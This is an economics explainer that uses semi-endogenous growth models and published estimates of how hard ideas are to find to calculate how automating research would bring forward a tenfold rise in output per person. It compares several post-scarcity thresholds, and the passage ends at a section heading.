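# How automating research changes the time to post-scarcity in endogenous growth models

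## Growth from ideas: the background to the calculation

Growth theory is the branch of economics that tries to explain why output per person rises over time. In the United States, output per person has risen by around 2% a year for the past 150 years, and much of the theory tries to explain that rise. Endogenous growth models, which economists developed from the 1980s onwards, attribute it to research, in which people look for new ideas that let the same number of workers produce more. If machines take over some of the research, ideas should arrive sooner, and so should any standard of living that depends on them. Anything that holds the machines back delays both. One such standard of living is post-scarcity, a loose term for a level of output at which ordinary material wants are cheap to meet. The models can therefore be used to calculate a date for post-scarcity, although the published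 papers mostly stop at growth rates.

Older growth theory did not include researchers. In Robert Solow's 1956 model, an economy accumulates capital (machines, buildings), but if the number of workers stays the same, each additional machine adds less output than the one before, so accumulation alone cannot keep output per person rising. Technology also had to improve, and Solow took its improvement as given. Economists call such growth exogenous because its source lies outside the model. Romer (1994), in *The Origins of Endogenous Growth*, described the newer work as treating growth as "an endogenous outcome of an economic system". The difference matters here because a model without researchers cannot show the effect of automating research.

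### Why one idea can raise everyone's output

The central argument comes from the economist Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics. His *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) separated rival goods from non-rival ones. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, as with a parking space or an hour of a surgeon's time. A design or a set of instructions is non-rival, because any number of people can follow it at once. In *Paul Romer* (2019), Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford whose papers supply most of the equations below, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy. Somebody had to discover that water with a little sugar and some cheap salts, in the right proportions, saves children with severe diarrhoea, but the formula could then save any number of children without running short.

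Romer's example is a factory that makes disk drives. Suppose 10,000 hours of engineering produce the design for a 20-megabyte drive. The firm can double its output of storage by building a second factory and hiring a second workforce, because both factories can use the same design. If the firm also doubles the engineering time and gets a design for a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories produce three times the original storage, so doubling every input, including engineering time, more than doubles output.

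Output per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, points out that an employer needs a million computers to equip a million workers, but somebody has to write the code for a spreadsheet only once. More car workers make more cars but not more cars per worker, whereas more researchers find more ideas, all of which everyone can use.

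A researcher's skills are rival, even though the ideas they produce are non-rival. Romer gives the example of the ability to add. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and neither person can be in two places at once. The calculation therefore needs two separate quantities, one for research work and one for the ideas it has produced so far.

Non-rivalry means that any number of people can use an idea at once, but actual use can be narrower. Patents keep some ideas out of general use for a while. Romer's theory needs patents, or something like them, because a firm that could not charge for its designs would have no reason to pay for research. Ideas also cross borders. As Jones notes in the 2021 paper, nobody thinks Luxembourg grows only because of ideas from its own researchers, so the research labour in a single country will usually be the wrong measure.

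### The idea production function

The idea production function is the equation that gives the rate of new ideas from research labour and the existing stock of ideas. In words: productivity grows faster when more people are doing research, and more slowly when they have already found a great deal. As a formula:

growth rate of A = g₀ × (S / S₀)^λ × A^(−β)

This is the equation in Jones's 2021 paper with the units changed. Jones writes the growth rate of A as R^λ × A^(−β), where R is the number of researchers. Dividing research labour by today's level and setting A to 1 today makes both factors equal 1 at the start, so growth today equals g₀, which one can take from productivity statistics.

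A chain of bakeries with a single test kitchen can illustrate the symbols. The cooks in the kitchen devise better methods, and every bakery adopts each method as soon as it exists.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the bakery chain | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Productivity: an index of useful ideas | Loaves per baker per hour, relative to today | 1 today |
| S | Effective research labour: all research work, in units of human researchers | Cooks at work in the test kitchen | Grows 6% a year |
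| S₀ | Research labour today | Cooks in the test kitchen today | The unit of measurement |
| g₀ | Growth rate of A today | How fast loaves per baker are rising now | 2% a year |
| λ | Duplication parameter | How many more improvements come from twice as many cooks | 1 |
| β | Difficulty parameter | How much harder the next improvement is once the easy ones are in the recipe book | 3 |

The values in the last column are illustrative, not a forecast. Their main advantage is that they give steady growth of 2%. Every figure derived from them is this reference's own calculation. All growth rates compound continuously.

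Two of the symbols need more explanation. The first is λ. At λ = 1, doubling the number of cooks doubles the rate of improvement. But two cooks may spend the same morning on the same trick with the yeast, in which case the second adds nothing. A value of λ below 1 allows for this duplication. At λ = 0.5, for example, doubling the number of cooks multiplies the rate of improvement by only about 1.4.

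The parameter β measures how fast research gets harder. At β = 3, once productivity has doubled, the factor A^(−β) has fallen to one eighth, so the same number of researchers produces an eighth of the percentage growth it used to. If λ is 1, keeping the old growth rate would take eight times as many researchers. Under that same assumption, a β of roughly 3 fits the aggregate US data, according to Jones. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones (2004) compares the situation to fishing in a pond with a limited stock, where each catch makes the next one harder. Earlier discoveries can also make research easier, because they give later researchers better tools.

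Many papers write the equation for the absolute increase in A, with an exponent φ on the stock of ideas, where β = 1 − φ. When β is between 0 and 1, φ is positive, and each researcher adds more to A than earlier researchers did, although the addition is a smaller percentage of A. When β is above 1, φ is negative, and each researcher adds less to A than earlier researchers did. The value β = 3 corresponds to φ = −2.

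Treating β as constant is a strong assumption for a calculation that runs until output has multiplied several times. Jones concedes in the 2019 article that there is no obvious reason why β should be constant. Ideas might be plentiful for a time and then scarce, or the reverse, just as diamond mines have rich veins and poor ones.

The last step is to link A to output. In Jones's models, output per person rises with A raised to some power. Setting that power to one makes output per person proportional to A, provided that capital keeps pace and the share of people working outside research stays the same. A tenfold rise in A then means a tenfold rise in output per person.

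### What keeps growth steady

The equation has two moving parts that pull against each other. A growing research workforce pushes the growth rate up and a growing stock of ideas drags it down. Growth holds steady only if they cancel. The term S^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of research labour, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal and solving gives

steady growth of A = λ × growth of research labour ÷ β

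In the worked example, the long-run growth rate of A is 1 × 6% ÷ 3, or 2% a year. An economy growing at a different rate gradually returns to this one. If A grows faster than 2%, the difficulty of research rises faster than the number of researchers, and growth slows. The reverse happens if A grows more slowly.

The formula comes from Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), a reply to Romer. Romer's 1990 equation is the special case β = 0, in which research never gets harder in percentage terms. A constant research workforce then produces constant growth for ever, and a larger one produces permanently faster growth. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result", but defended the choice because recent history gave no sign of opportunities running out. Jones argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts Romer's equation.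 Research effort has grown enormously while productivity growth has stayed level or declined. With β = 0 and the other values of the worked example, growth would climb from 2% to about 40% a year within fifty years.

Economists call the version with β above zero semi-endogenous. Growth still comes from research inside the model, but it continues only while research labour keeps growing, because ideas get harder to find. If people do all the research, research labour can grow no faster than the population in the long run, since the share of people who work as researchers cannot rise for ever. Population growth comes from outside the model, which is why the name includes "semi". "Endogenous growth" can mean all research-based models or only those like Romer's, in which a fixed research workforce is enough to sustain growth. Economists often call the second group "fully endogenous".

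If the number of researchers stays fixed at today's level, S/S₀ remains 1 and the growth rate is g₀ × A^(−β), which falls as A rises. Solving the equation gives A^β = 1 + β × g₀ × t after t years, and a growth rate of g₀ ÷ (1 + β × g₀ × t). Growth therefore becomes very slow but never stops. In the worked example, it halves to 1% after about 17 years and falls to 0.5% after 50. After a century, productivity is 1.9 times its starting level, compared with 7.4 times if research labour grows at 6% a year.

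No population grows at 6% a year, so research labour can grow as fast as the worked example assumes only if the share of people in research, or their skill, keeps rising. Something like this has been going on for decades. Jones (2021) attributes only about 20% of US growth since 1950 to population growth, and the rest to more education, a better match of people to jobs, and a rising share of people in research. These sources run out eventually. If research labour grew at 1% a year instead, the steady growth rate with β = 3 would be a third of one per cent. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) therefore treats stagnation as a highly plausible outcome for this century if nothing else changes.

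### Automating research, and the date

Automating research means using machines for tasks that researchers do now. A post on the OECD.AI blog, *Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion?*, mentions sifting large volumes of data and ruling out unworkable combinations of ideas before anyone tries them. In the equation, this work adds to S, which is measured in human researchers, so a machine that does the work of ten researchers adds ten. Research labour then no longer depends on population alone, and population growth need no longer cap steady growth.

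Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theoretical literature, distinguish automating production from automating research. A robot that bakes bread is capital that only its own bakery can use, whereas a machine in the test kitchen adds to a recipe book that every bakery shares. Of the two, only the test kitchen machine changes S. They find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while the effect of automating research alone is less certain and depends partly on whether research can run in parallel, which is the issue λ describes.

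The calculation finds the date at which A reaches the threshold and how that date moves when S changes. In the worked example, the threshold is ten times today's output per person. A rise of that size has a precedent of sorts. Romer opened his 1990 paper by noting that an hour of work in the United States produced ten times as much value as it had a hundred years before.

Most published models do not estimate the time to post-scarcity because they were built to study other questions. Trammell and Korinek ask when AI would end the long era of constant growth, and how it would affect wages and labour's share of income. Davidson does include a date, but he asks whether gross world product will grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100, which leaves open how rich people would be when that happens.

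Finding the date of post-scarcity means starting from A = 1, choosing a path for S, and following the growth equation forward until A crosses the threshold. The long-run growth rate is not enough, because automation can bring the date forward without changing that rate. Suppose automation doubles research labour overnight in the worked example, and research labour then continues to grow at 6% a year from the higher level. Growth jumps to 4%, then falls back towards 2% as ideas get harder to find more quickly than before. The long-run growth rate is unchanged, but productivity ends up about 26% above the path it would otherwise have followed, equivalent to about eleven and a half years of growth at 2%. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, explains that in idea-based models the size of the population changes either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income. In semi-endogenous models it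 changes the level, which affects the date because the threshold for post-scarcity is also a level.

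## Choosing a measurable threshold for post-scarcity

The growth equation gives a value of A for every year, and nothing in it changes when A passes 4, or 10, or 1,000. Growth models contain no state called post-scarcity, so anyone who wants a date must first choose a level of output. Let X stand for that level, as a multiple of today's output per person. If growth is steady, the date follows from X in one line:

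years to reach X = ln X ÷ growth rate

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At the worked example's 2% growth rate, output takes about 104 years to reach eight times today's level and about 115 years to reach ten times. All dates in this section based on 2% growth are this report's own calculations.

People who promise post-scarcity seldom give a measurable threshold for it. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Stevenson quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, on "radical abundance" and Elon Musk on a world with "no scarcity". Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *Economic Growth in the Age of Transformative AI*, describe the post-scarcity scenario as "unprecedented economic growth and abundance". None of these phrases gives a number to use in an equation, and survey data don't either. Stevenson reports that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income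 in both rich and poor countries, with no clear point at which more income stops helping, though she does not rule out that such a point exists.

In models of explosive growth, the growth rate keeps rising and output becomes infinite at a finite date. That date is the wrong threshold for post-scarcity, because no real economy can produce an infinite amount and people would be very rich some time before then. For example, if growth starts at 2% a year and rises in proportion to A, output becomes infinite in year 50 but passes ten times today's level in year 45. This threshold would also give no date in the worked example with human researchers only, where output never becomes infinite.

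### A multiple of today's income

The best-known forecast of this kind is Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), which predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. That takes growth of between 1.4% and 2.1% a year. Assuming an eightfold rise, no major wars and little population growth, Keynes concluded that the "economic problem", meaning the struggle for subsistence, might be solved or nearly so.

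Keynes based his reasoning on a distinction between absolute and relative needs. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours have, and feel relative needs only because satisfying those needs puts them above their neighbours. He thought that relative needs might be insatiable, but that people would at some point satisfy their absolute needs and turn their energies elsewhere. His multiple was in effect a guess at where that point lies.

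Keynes's growth forecast has held up well. According to the blog Social Democracy 21st Century (2014), which uses Angus Maddison's historical estimates, British output per person rose 3.7 times between 1930 and 2001, from $5,441 to $20,127. At the same pace, it would reach about 6.3 times its 1930 level by 2030. An article in the Milken Institute Review reports that average incomes grew sixfold over the past hundred years. Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, judges that the rich countries will reach or exceed Keynes's multiple on time.

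Keynes suggested a fifteen-hour week to share out the remaining work, but the way of life he expected has not followed. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since. The economic historian Brad DeLong thinks few people in 1870 would have doubted that becoming more than ten times richer would produce a utopia. Humanity had become that much richer by 2010 without reaching one.

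A multiple of income is easy to compute and has a historical record, but it measures only output, not how quickly output grows. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, calculates that at 7% growth, people who have children at 30 could expect those children to become eight times richer than themselves. Growth at that rate would achieve in thirty years the gain Keynes predicted over a century.

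Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that real GDP tracks prosperity well across countries and decades, but poorly across different possible futures. Statisticians weight the growth of each good by its share of spending. In one of his examples, one good after another becomes free and unlimited, yet measured growth never changes, because people have by then moved their spending to newer goods that are still scarce. Two futures could therefore both reach an output threshold of X = 10 and differ greatly in how well people live.

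### A fixed standard for everyone on Earth

A fixed material standard comes closer to Keynes's idea of absolute needs. X is then the standard divided by the present income of the people furthest below it. An article in Project Syndicate on the book *A Century of Plenty* describes such a goal, for the world's poorest to live as well by 2100 as people in Switzerland do.

A less ambitious threshold is today's average output per person in Britain. According to *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a blog post from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Mali's output per person is roughly 1/25 of Britain's. X for Mali is therefore 25, which would take 161 years to reach at 2% annual growth. Reaching it by 2100 would require growth of more than 4% a year, and some Malians would still be well below the average.

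### Spending on goods that stay scarce

Many arguments for post-scarcity start from falling costs and conclude that scarcity ends once machines make food, clothing and software for almost nothing. The usual objection is that people will spend what they save on things in fixed supply, such as land, and compete as hard as before.

The share of spending that goes to scarce goods is an unreliable measure for dating post-scarcity, because it can rise as more goods become free. Free goods take up no spending, so a larger share of every budget goes to whatever is still scarce. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) offers a more workable test, in which an automated sector is abundant when total spending on its product, and not just the price, falls towards zero as productivity rises.

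Song's model has an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a third good that stands for all other resources. People divide whatever they do not spend on the automated good between the other two in a fixed proportion. It follows that

rent on land = constant × (total resources − spending on the automated good)

The effect on land rents depends on how much more of the automated good people buy when its price falls. If the price halves and people buy less than twice as much, they spend less on it, and the money they save pushes up rents. If they buy exactly twice as much, rents stay the same. If they buy more than twice as much, they have less left over for land, and rents fall. In Song's simulations of the three cases, which use synthetic numbers and start each person with resources of 10, the price of land rises by 7.1, stays the same, or falls by 3.7. Song discloses that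 generative AI did much of the derivation and drafting and that a final human check was still to come, but the rent equation is easy to verify from the budget constraint.

The objection is therefore right that falling costs are not enough for abundance, because extra demand can use up all the savings. But the claim that spending must move to land holds only if demand for the cheap good grows more slowly than productivity. A fixed supply does not guarantee scarcity either. Song finds that the rent on a fixed stock of computing hardware can fall almost to zero if better technology lets the same stock meet all demand.

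There is some historical support for the objection. The Social Market Foundation cites William Nordhaus's finding that over half a century, services that are hard to automate took a growing share of GDP while farming and manufacturing lost share. This is good evidence that spending moves to whatever stays expensive. It is weaker evidence about land, because the supply of land is fixed, while a country can expand services by training more workers, such as nurses. Trammell estimates a roughly 1 in 3 chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or the human touch, permanently holds back GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold.

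A usable threshold has to exclude status goods, which Song's model also leaves out. If one person can rise in rank only when another falls, more output cannot satisfy everyone, whatever the value of X.

Suppose the spending test sets the threshold at essential goods taking a tenth of the resources they take now. If demand for them stays at today's level, productivity in making them must rise tenfold, which takes 115 years at 2% growth a year. If demand grows half as fast as productivity, productivity must rise a hundredfold, which takes 230 years. If demand grows as fast as productivity, the economy never reaches the threshold.

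### An economy that no longer needs human work

This threshold depends on who does the work, and no particular value of X marks it. If people kept today's consumption and used all productivity growth to work less, a 40-hour week would shrink to Keynes's fifteen hours after 49 years, when productivity reached 2.7 times today's level (X = 2.7). But no finite rise in productivity would bring the hours to zero, which requires machines to take over every remaining task.

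Such an economy need not be very rich when it arrives. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note behind the Coefficient Giving post, has a central scenario in which machines take over all remaining tasks in the leading economies within 15 years, while growth climbs from 2% to 18% a year. Adding up the growth along that path gives an income of only about 3.7 times the starting level when the last task goes, just below the bottom of Keynes's range. Ten times follows about five years later. (Both figures are this reference's arithmetic.)

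| Threshold | What it measures | X | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes's forecast | Average output | 4 to 8 | 69 to 104 |
| Ten times today's income | Average output | 10 | 115 |
| Today's British average in Mali | Output where it is lowest | 25 | 161 |
| Essentials take a tenth of today's resources | Spending on goods that machines make | 10 to 100, or none | 115 to 230, or never |
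| Fifteen-hour week at today's consumption | Hours of necessary work | 2.7 | 49 |
| No human work | Share of tasks that machines do | None | No date |

### Average abundance and universal abundance

Output per person is an average, but it is often misread as everyone's income. Stevenson describes the "Engels' pause" in Britain between 1760 and 1840, when output per person rose but real wages stagnated or barely grew. Dating prosperity from the rise in output per person would have placed it a working lifetime or more too early for most people.

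Countries can likewise automate at different times. In Latham-Proença's model, a firm automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Machine costs fall at the same rate everywhere, but in poorer countries machines cost more to finance and run, and labour is cheaper, so firms there automate later. The lag equals the time machine costs take to halve, multiplied by the number of halvings needed to offset the higher ratio of machine cost to labour cost. If that ratio is ten times higher in the poorer country and machine costs halve every three years, the lag is about ten years.

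The note's central value is ten years, and the tested range is 5 to 20. Ten years also fits the record of recent technologies. The slowest countries got the internet, personal computers and mobile phones six to eight years after the fastest. The central value adds a few years to that lag because poorer countries also use a technology less intensively once they have it.

Even a lag that is constant in years widens the income gap, because the leading economies grow faster while the others wait. The gap stops widening once both have the full boost to growth. With a boost of 16 percentage points and a lag of ten years, a poorer economy ends up with about a fifth of the income it would have had without the lag.

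The effect on the date is milder. Latham-Proença groups together the low- and middle-income countries other than China, with an average income of $4,200 and ordinary growth of 2.5% a year. On this reference's arithmetic, the group would reach ten times that income after about 20 years with no lag, and after about 28½ years with one. Provided the full boost has arrived by then, the general rule is

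extra years = lag × boost ÷ (boost + ordinary growth)

which here gives 10 × 16 ÷ 18.5, or 8.6 years. The result is below ten because ordinary growth continues during the wait. It is also fairly robust. The 18% growth rate is a benchmark that Latham-Proença took from another paper's numerical scenario, and if machines take over only half of the remaining tasks, growth ends at 7.7%. The final income gap then shrinks from a factor of 5 to 1.8, but the extra wait only falls to about seven years.

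Even if every country eventually reaches post-scarcity, a lag of this size can leave a lasting gap. Coefficient Giving argues that the gap closes quickly only if poorer countries later grow faster than the leaders. If growth stays high everywhere, the gap is permanent. The lag matters less for a fixed threshold, since a country can cross it while remaining far behind the leaders, but the time to cross also depends on the country's starting income. Ten times today's British income is 250 times Mali's, so if both countries grew at 2%, Britain would reach that level in 115 years and Mali in 276.

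### Why the worked example uses ten

Ten times today's average output is slightly above the top of Keynes's range. Rich countries have nearly reached the top of that range without any general sense that scarcity has ended. Romer noted an earlier tenfold rise, so the calculation does not depend on growth far outside experience. That rise did not bring post-scarcity, however, and another may not either. The choice of ten is a convention, and at 2% growth every doubling of X adds 35 years to the time needed to reach the threshold.

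## Computing the date with human researchers only

The date without automation is the baseline for measuring how far automation moves the date. Solving the growth equation for the year in which productivity reaches the threshold gives this baseline. All dates in this section are this report's own calculations, including those that start from published estimates.

### From the growth equation to a date

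The idea production function sets the growth rate of A equal to g₀ × (S/S₀)^λ × A^(−β). The growth rate is the yearly increase in A, written dA/dt, divided by A. Multiplying both sides by A^β puts everything that involves A on the left:

A^(β−1) × dA/dt = g₀ × (S/S₀)^λ

The left-hand side is the rate at which A^β ÷ β rises. Adding up both sides from today, when A is 1, to year t gives

(A^β − 1) ÷ β = g₀ × R(t)

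Here R(t) is cumulative research, the running total of (S/S₀)^λ. When λ is 1, its unit is a year of research at today's level, or a research-year for short. A year in which the test kitchen has today's number of cooks adds 1 to the total, and a year with twice as many adds 2. Rearranging gives

A^β = 1 + β × g₀ × R(t)

Productivity reaches the threshold when A equals X, so the cumulative research requirement is

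R* = (X^β − 1) ÷ (β × g₀)

In the worked example, X^β − 1 is 999 and β × g₀ is 0.06, so R* is 16,650 research-years. The size of the workforce does not change R*, only how quickly people complete it. The timing of the work does not change R* either, because early and late research-years count the same.

If research labour grows at a constant rate n and λ is 1, cumulative research after t years is (e^(nt) − 1) ÷ n. Setting this equal to R* and solving for t gives

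years to the threshold = ln(1 + n × R*) ÷ n

At 6% growth, the answer is ln(1,000) ÷ 0.06, or about 115 years. This matches the result of the simpler formula in the previous section because the example starts in steady growth. At 1% growth, the answer is about 512 years. If research labour stays constant, the workforce completes one research-year per year and needs 16,650 years.

| Productivity reaches | Research-years needed | Years at 6% growth in research labour | Years at 1% | Years with constant research labour |
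|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 117 | 35 | 77 | 117 |
| 4 times | 1,050 | 69 | 244 | 1,050 |
| 8 times | 8,517 | 104 | 446 | 8,517 |
| 10 times | 16,650 | 115 | 512 | 16,650 |

The gaps are so wide because most of the research is needed near the end. With β = 3, each doubling of productivity takes eight times as much research as the one before. The first doubling takes 117 research-years, while going from 8 to 10 times today's level takes more than 8,000, almost half the total. A workforce that grows 6% a year reaches the threshold after 115 years, when it is a thousand times its present size, and does half of all the research in the last eleven and a half years. After 115 years of 1% growth, the workforce is only about three times its present size. It has done 216 research-years, a little over 1% of the requirement, and productivity is 2.4 times today's level.

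The figure of 16,650 years is useful as a measure of how much research the threshold requires under these parameters. It is unsuitable as a forecast because it depends on one equation with fixed parameters holding for longer than agriculture has existed.

### Setting the parameters from data

The main evidence for a β of about 3 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The figures here for the whole US economy are from the 2017 working-paper version. The paper measures the output of research by the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), averaged over each decade. TFP is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The paper measures the input by US investment in "intellectual property products", mostly research and development but also software, books, music and films. Dividing this spending by the average earnings of men with at least four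 years of college gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

By this measure, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year. Research productivity, meaning TFP growth per researcher, has fallen by a factor of 41, or just over 5% a year. Most of that fall comes from the increase in researchers, while slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of 2. Bloom and colleagues calculate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

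If λ is 1, research productivity in the growth equation is proportional to A^(−β), so it falls β times as fast as A rises. TFP has grown by about 1.5% a year. Dividing the rate at which research productivity has fallen by this growth rate gives the working paper's estimate for the whole economy, β = 3.4.

An estimate of β applies only to the measure of A it came from. For computer chips, where A is the density of transistors, Bloom and colleagues find a β of only 0.2. Research productivity for chips has fallen about 7% a year, faster than in the economy as a whole, but β is low because density has grown 35% a year. For corn yields, one version of the estimate is 7.2. Using the chip industry's β in the worked example would shorten the time from 115 years to 38, but that result would describe an economy in which everything improved as readily as transistors.

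TFP also has to be converted to output per person, because the threshold is defined in those terms. When TFP rises, the return on investment rises, so the economy accumulates more capital and output per person grows by more than TFP does. If capital earns a third of all income, a common assumption, output per person in the long run is proportional to TFP to the power of 1.5. For output per person to reach ten times today's level, TFP must therefore reach about 4.6 times today's.

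With that threshold, β = 3.4 and TFP growth of 1.5%, R* is about 3,600 research-years. Research labour that grows 4.3% a year completes them in 117 years. Skipping the conversion and using a tenfold rise in TFP itself would give 178 years, so this units error would add about 60 years to the estimate.

The 117 years is close to the worked example's 115 partly by coincidence. In terms of output per person, the estimate of 3.4 becomes about 2.3, so ideas get harder to find more slowly than in the worked example. But research labour also grows more slowly, and the two differences nearly cancel. They no longer cancel when research labour departs from its past path. If it grows at 1%, the estimate gives 361 years, while the worked example gives 512.

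Among the other parameters, g₀ has a fairly small effect on the date. Lowering today's TFP growth from 1.5% to 1% raises R* by half but moves the date only from 117 to 127 years away, because a growing workforce completes the extra research quickly.

λ is harder to set, because a record of steady growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β. Bloom and colleagues take λ to be 1. In the worked example, halving λ to 0.5 and β to 1.5 leaves steady growth at 2% and the date at 115 years. With research labour growing at 1%, however, the date falls from 512 years to 362, and with constant research labour it falls from 16,650 years to 1,021. Two sets of parameters can fit the past equally well and still disagree by centuries about a future in which research labour grows at a different rate.

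### The dispute over β

Some objections to the estimate of β concern its interpretation more than its size. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, questions the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark for whether ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues largely concede the point, writing that a more accurate title might be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. At β = 1, for instance, a researcher adds the same absolute amount to A over time, but that amount is a shrinking percentage of A. The objection doesn't change the date, because the formula uses the measured decline however it is interpreted.

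The measurements are also open to question. The working paper acknowledges that part of TFP growth may come from moving workers and capital to better uses rather than from new ideas, and that the research input could include work done abroad. It argues that reasonable adjustments to the measurements would leave the basic result intact. That seems right for the sign of β, but the date depends on its size, which is less certain.

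Ekerdt and Wu (2024) raise a more damaging objection in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*. They argue that research productivity fell partly because the average researcher became less able. They define researchers as people in science, engineering and related jobs whose main activity is research or development. In the United States, this group grew from 0.6% of the labour force in 1960 to 1.4% in 2017. If the most able people were already in research, the newcomers would have lowered average ability.

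No survey records research ability, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay. In surveys that follow the same graduates over several years, researchers who were about to leave the profession earned around 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that marginal researchers are less able than average. Pay has also become more unequal among researchers and among other graduates, as one would expect if higher education expanded and brought in people with a wider range of ability. Ekerdt and Wu fit a model to these patterns and estimate that average research ability fell by 48.9% between 1960 and 2017, almost entirely because more people went to college.

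The earlier paper's deflator does not solve the problem. The paper divides research spending by the average graduate wage to adjust for quality, but if graduates become less able, that wage falls relative to the price of a given amount of ability, and the same spending appears to buy more research than it does.

Ekerdt and Wu start from a count of researchers that grows 2.6% a year. With TFP growth of 1.5%, this gives a β of 1.72, about half the estimate of 3.4, before any correction for the fall in ability. That correction lowers β to 0.93, which makes long-run growth for a given rate of population growth 1.85 times as high as with a β of 1.72.

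Both values are uncertain. The draft also reports that the number of researchers rose sixfold over the 57 years, or about 3.1% a year rather than 2.6%. At that rate, β would be about 2.1 before the correction and 1.3 after it. The estimate of ability also depends on attributing all of the rise in pay inequality among graduates to changes in who goes to college and who goes into research. If some of the rise had other causes, the fall in ability could be smaller, and the true β would then be higher.

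Later work supports the direction of the result. In the appendix to the journal version, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) estimate that ability fell by 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. They also report that inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s collected around 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. They acknowledge that the later inventors may have been less experienced rather than less able. The later inventors may also have had more to learn before they could contribute, in which case part of the decline is a real increase in difficulty and belongs in β.

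Other methods widen the range of estimates. Ekerdt and Wu list earlier values of φ that correspond to a β from 0.12 to 20, and they give the published version of Bloom and colleagues' estimate as φ = −2.1, or β = 3.1. The value of 0.12 comes from a study of the people expelled to Germany after the Second World War.

The next table shows how the main candidates change the date. In each row, A is TFP, today's TFP growth is 1.5%, and the threshold is a tenfold rise in output per person.

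| β | Basis of the estimate | R* in research-years | Years if research labour keeps its past growth | Years at 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | Bloom and colleagues, working paper | 3,604 | 117 (at 4.3%) | 361 |
| 3.1 | Bloom and colleagues, published version | 2,486 | 109 (at 4.3%) | 325 |
| 1.72 | Ekerdt and Wu, before the correction | 505 | 102 (at 2.6%) | 180 |
| 0.93 | Ekerdt and Wu, after the correction | 227 | 102 (at 1.4%) | 119 |

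If research labour keeps growing at its past rate, the dispute hardly changes the date. All four rows describe roughly the same history of growth, so extending that history gives roughly the same date. The correction for ability does not change the date at all, because it lowers β and the past growth of effective research labour together.

At 1% growth, the time to reach the threshold ranges from 119 to 361 years. A low β means the threshold needs less research in total, so slower workforce growth delays it much less. Falling ability is also a temporary problem in Ekerdt and Wu's account. It ends when the share of people in research stops rising, whereas a high β keeps making research harder for as long as productivity grows.

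### When population growth slows

The number of human researchers cannot keep growing 6% a year forever. If the US labour force grows 1% a year and the number of researchers grows 6%, the share of workers in research rises 5% a year. Starting from 1.4%, that share would pass 100% after about 85 years, three decades before the economy reached the threshold. Training researchers better and recruiting from other countries could only delay reaching this limit.

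From then on, research labour grows only as fast as the population, so slower population growth means a later date. If research labour in the worked example grows at 6% for 50 years and at 1% afterwards, productivity reaches ten times today's level after about 271 years, compared with 115 if growth stays at 6%. If research labour stops growing after 50 years, the total rises to about 863 years.

A shrinking population is worse still, because it limits the total research that people will ever do. If research labour declined by 1% a year from today, all future research would add up to 100 research-years, and productivity in the worked example would level off at 1.9 times its present value. If the decline began after 50 years of growth at 6%, productivity would level off at about 5.2 times its present value. Neither case has a human-only date for a threshold of ten. A low β does not always produce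 a date either. Even at 0.93, the table above gives a requirement of 227 research-years, more than twice what a workforce shrinking by 1% a year from today could supply.

Some of the slowdown may be avoidable. Only a small share of the labour force does research, so governments could in principle offset decades of weak population growth by moving more people into research. In the formula, doubling that share doubles the research done each year if average ability doesn't fall, but under β = 3 each doubling of productivity needs eight times as much research as the last.

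### Years saved depend on the baseline

People often express the benefit of automated research as years saved. This is the human-only date minus the date with automation, so it includes all the uncertainty in the human-only date. If automation doubles research labour overnight, as in the first section, and the workforce then grows at the same rate as it would have without automation, it will meet the requirement R* when the human-only workforce would have met half of R*.

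| Growth of research labour | Years without the doubling | Years with it | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 115 | 104 | 11.5 |
| 1% | 512 | 443 | 69 |
| None | 16,650 | 8,325 | 8,325 |

The machines do the same thing in every row, so the time saved grows from about a decade to thousands of years only because the human workforce would have taken longer without them. If the human workforce would never have reached the threshold, the time saved is infinite.

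An estimate of years saved therefore means little without the growth rate of human research labour, the value of β and the units of A that it assumes. An author can get a large saving by assuming that human research will stagnate, without claiming anything about how capable the machines are. Giving the dates with and without automation shows the reader whether a large saving comes from a late date without automation or an early date with it.

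## Choosing the equation that links researchers to ideas

The dates so far come from one equation, in which ideas get harder to find as productivity rises. Growth theorists disagree about that equation. Other equations can fit the same record of roughly 2% growth, but they give different dates once research labour departs from its past path, as it would under automation.

The models differ in how far the post-scarcity date moves when research labour increases tenfold overnight. To make them comparable, each is set so that output per person grows 2% a year today, which puts the threshold 115 years away. All dates in this section are this reference's own calculations, including those that start from published parameters.

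### Fully endogenous and semi-endogenous models

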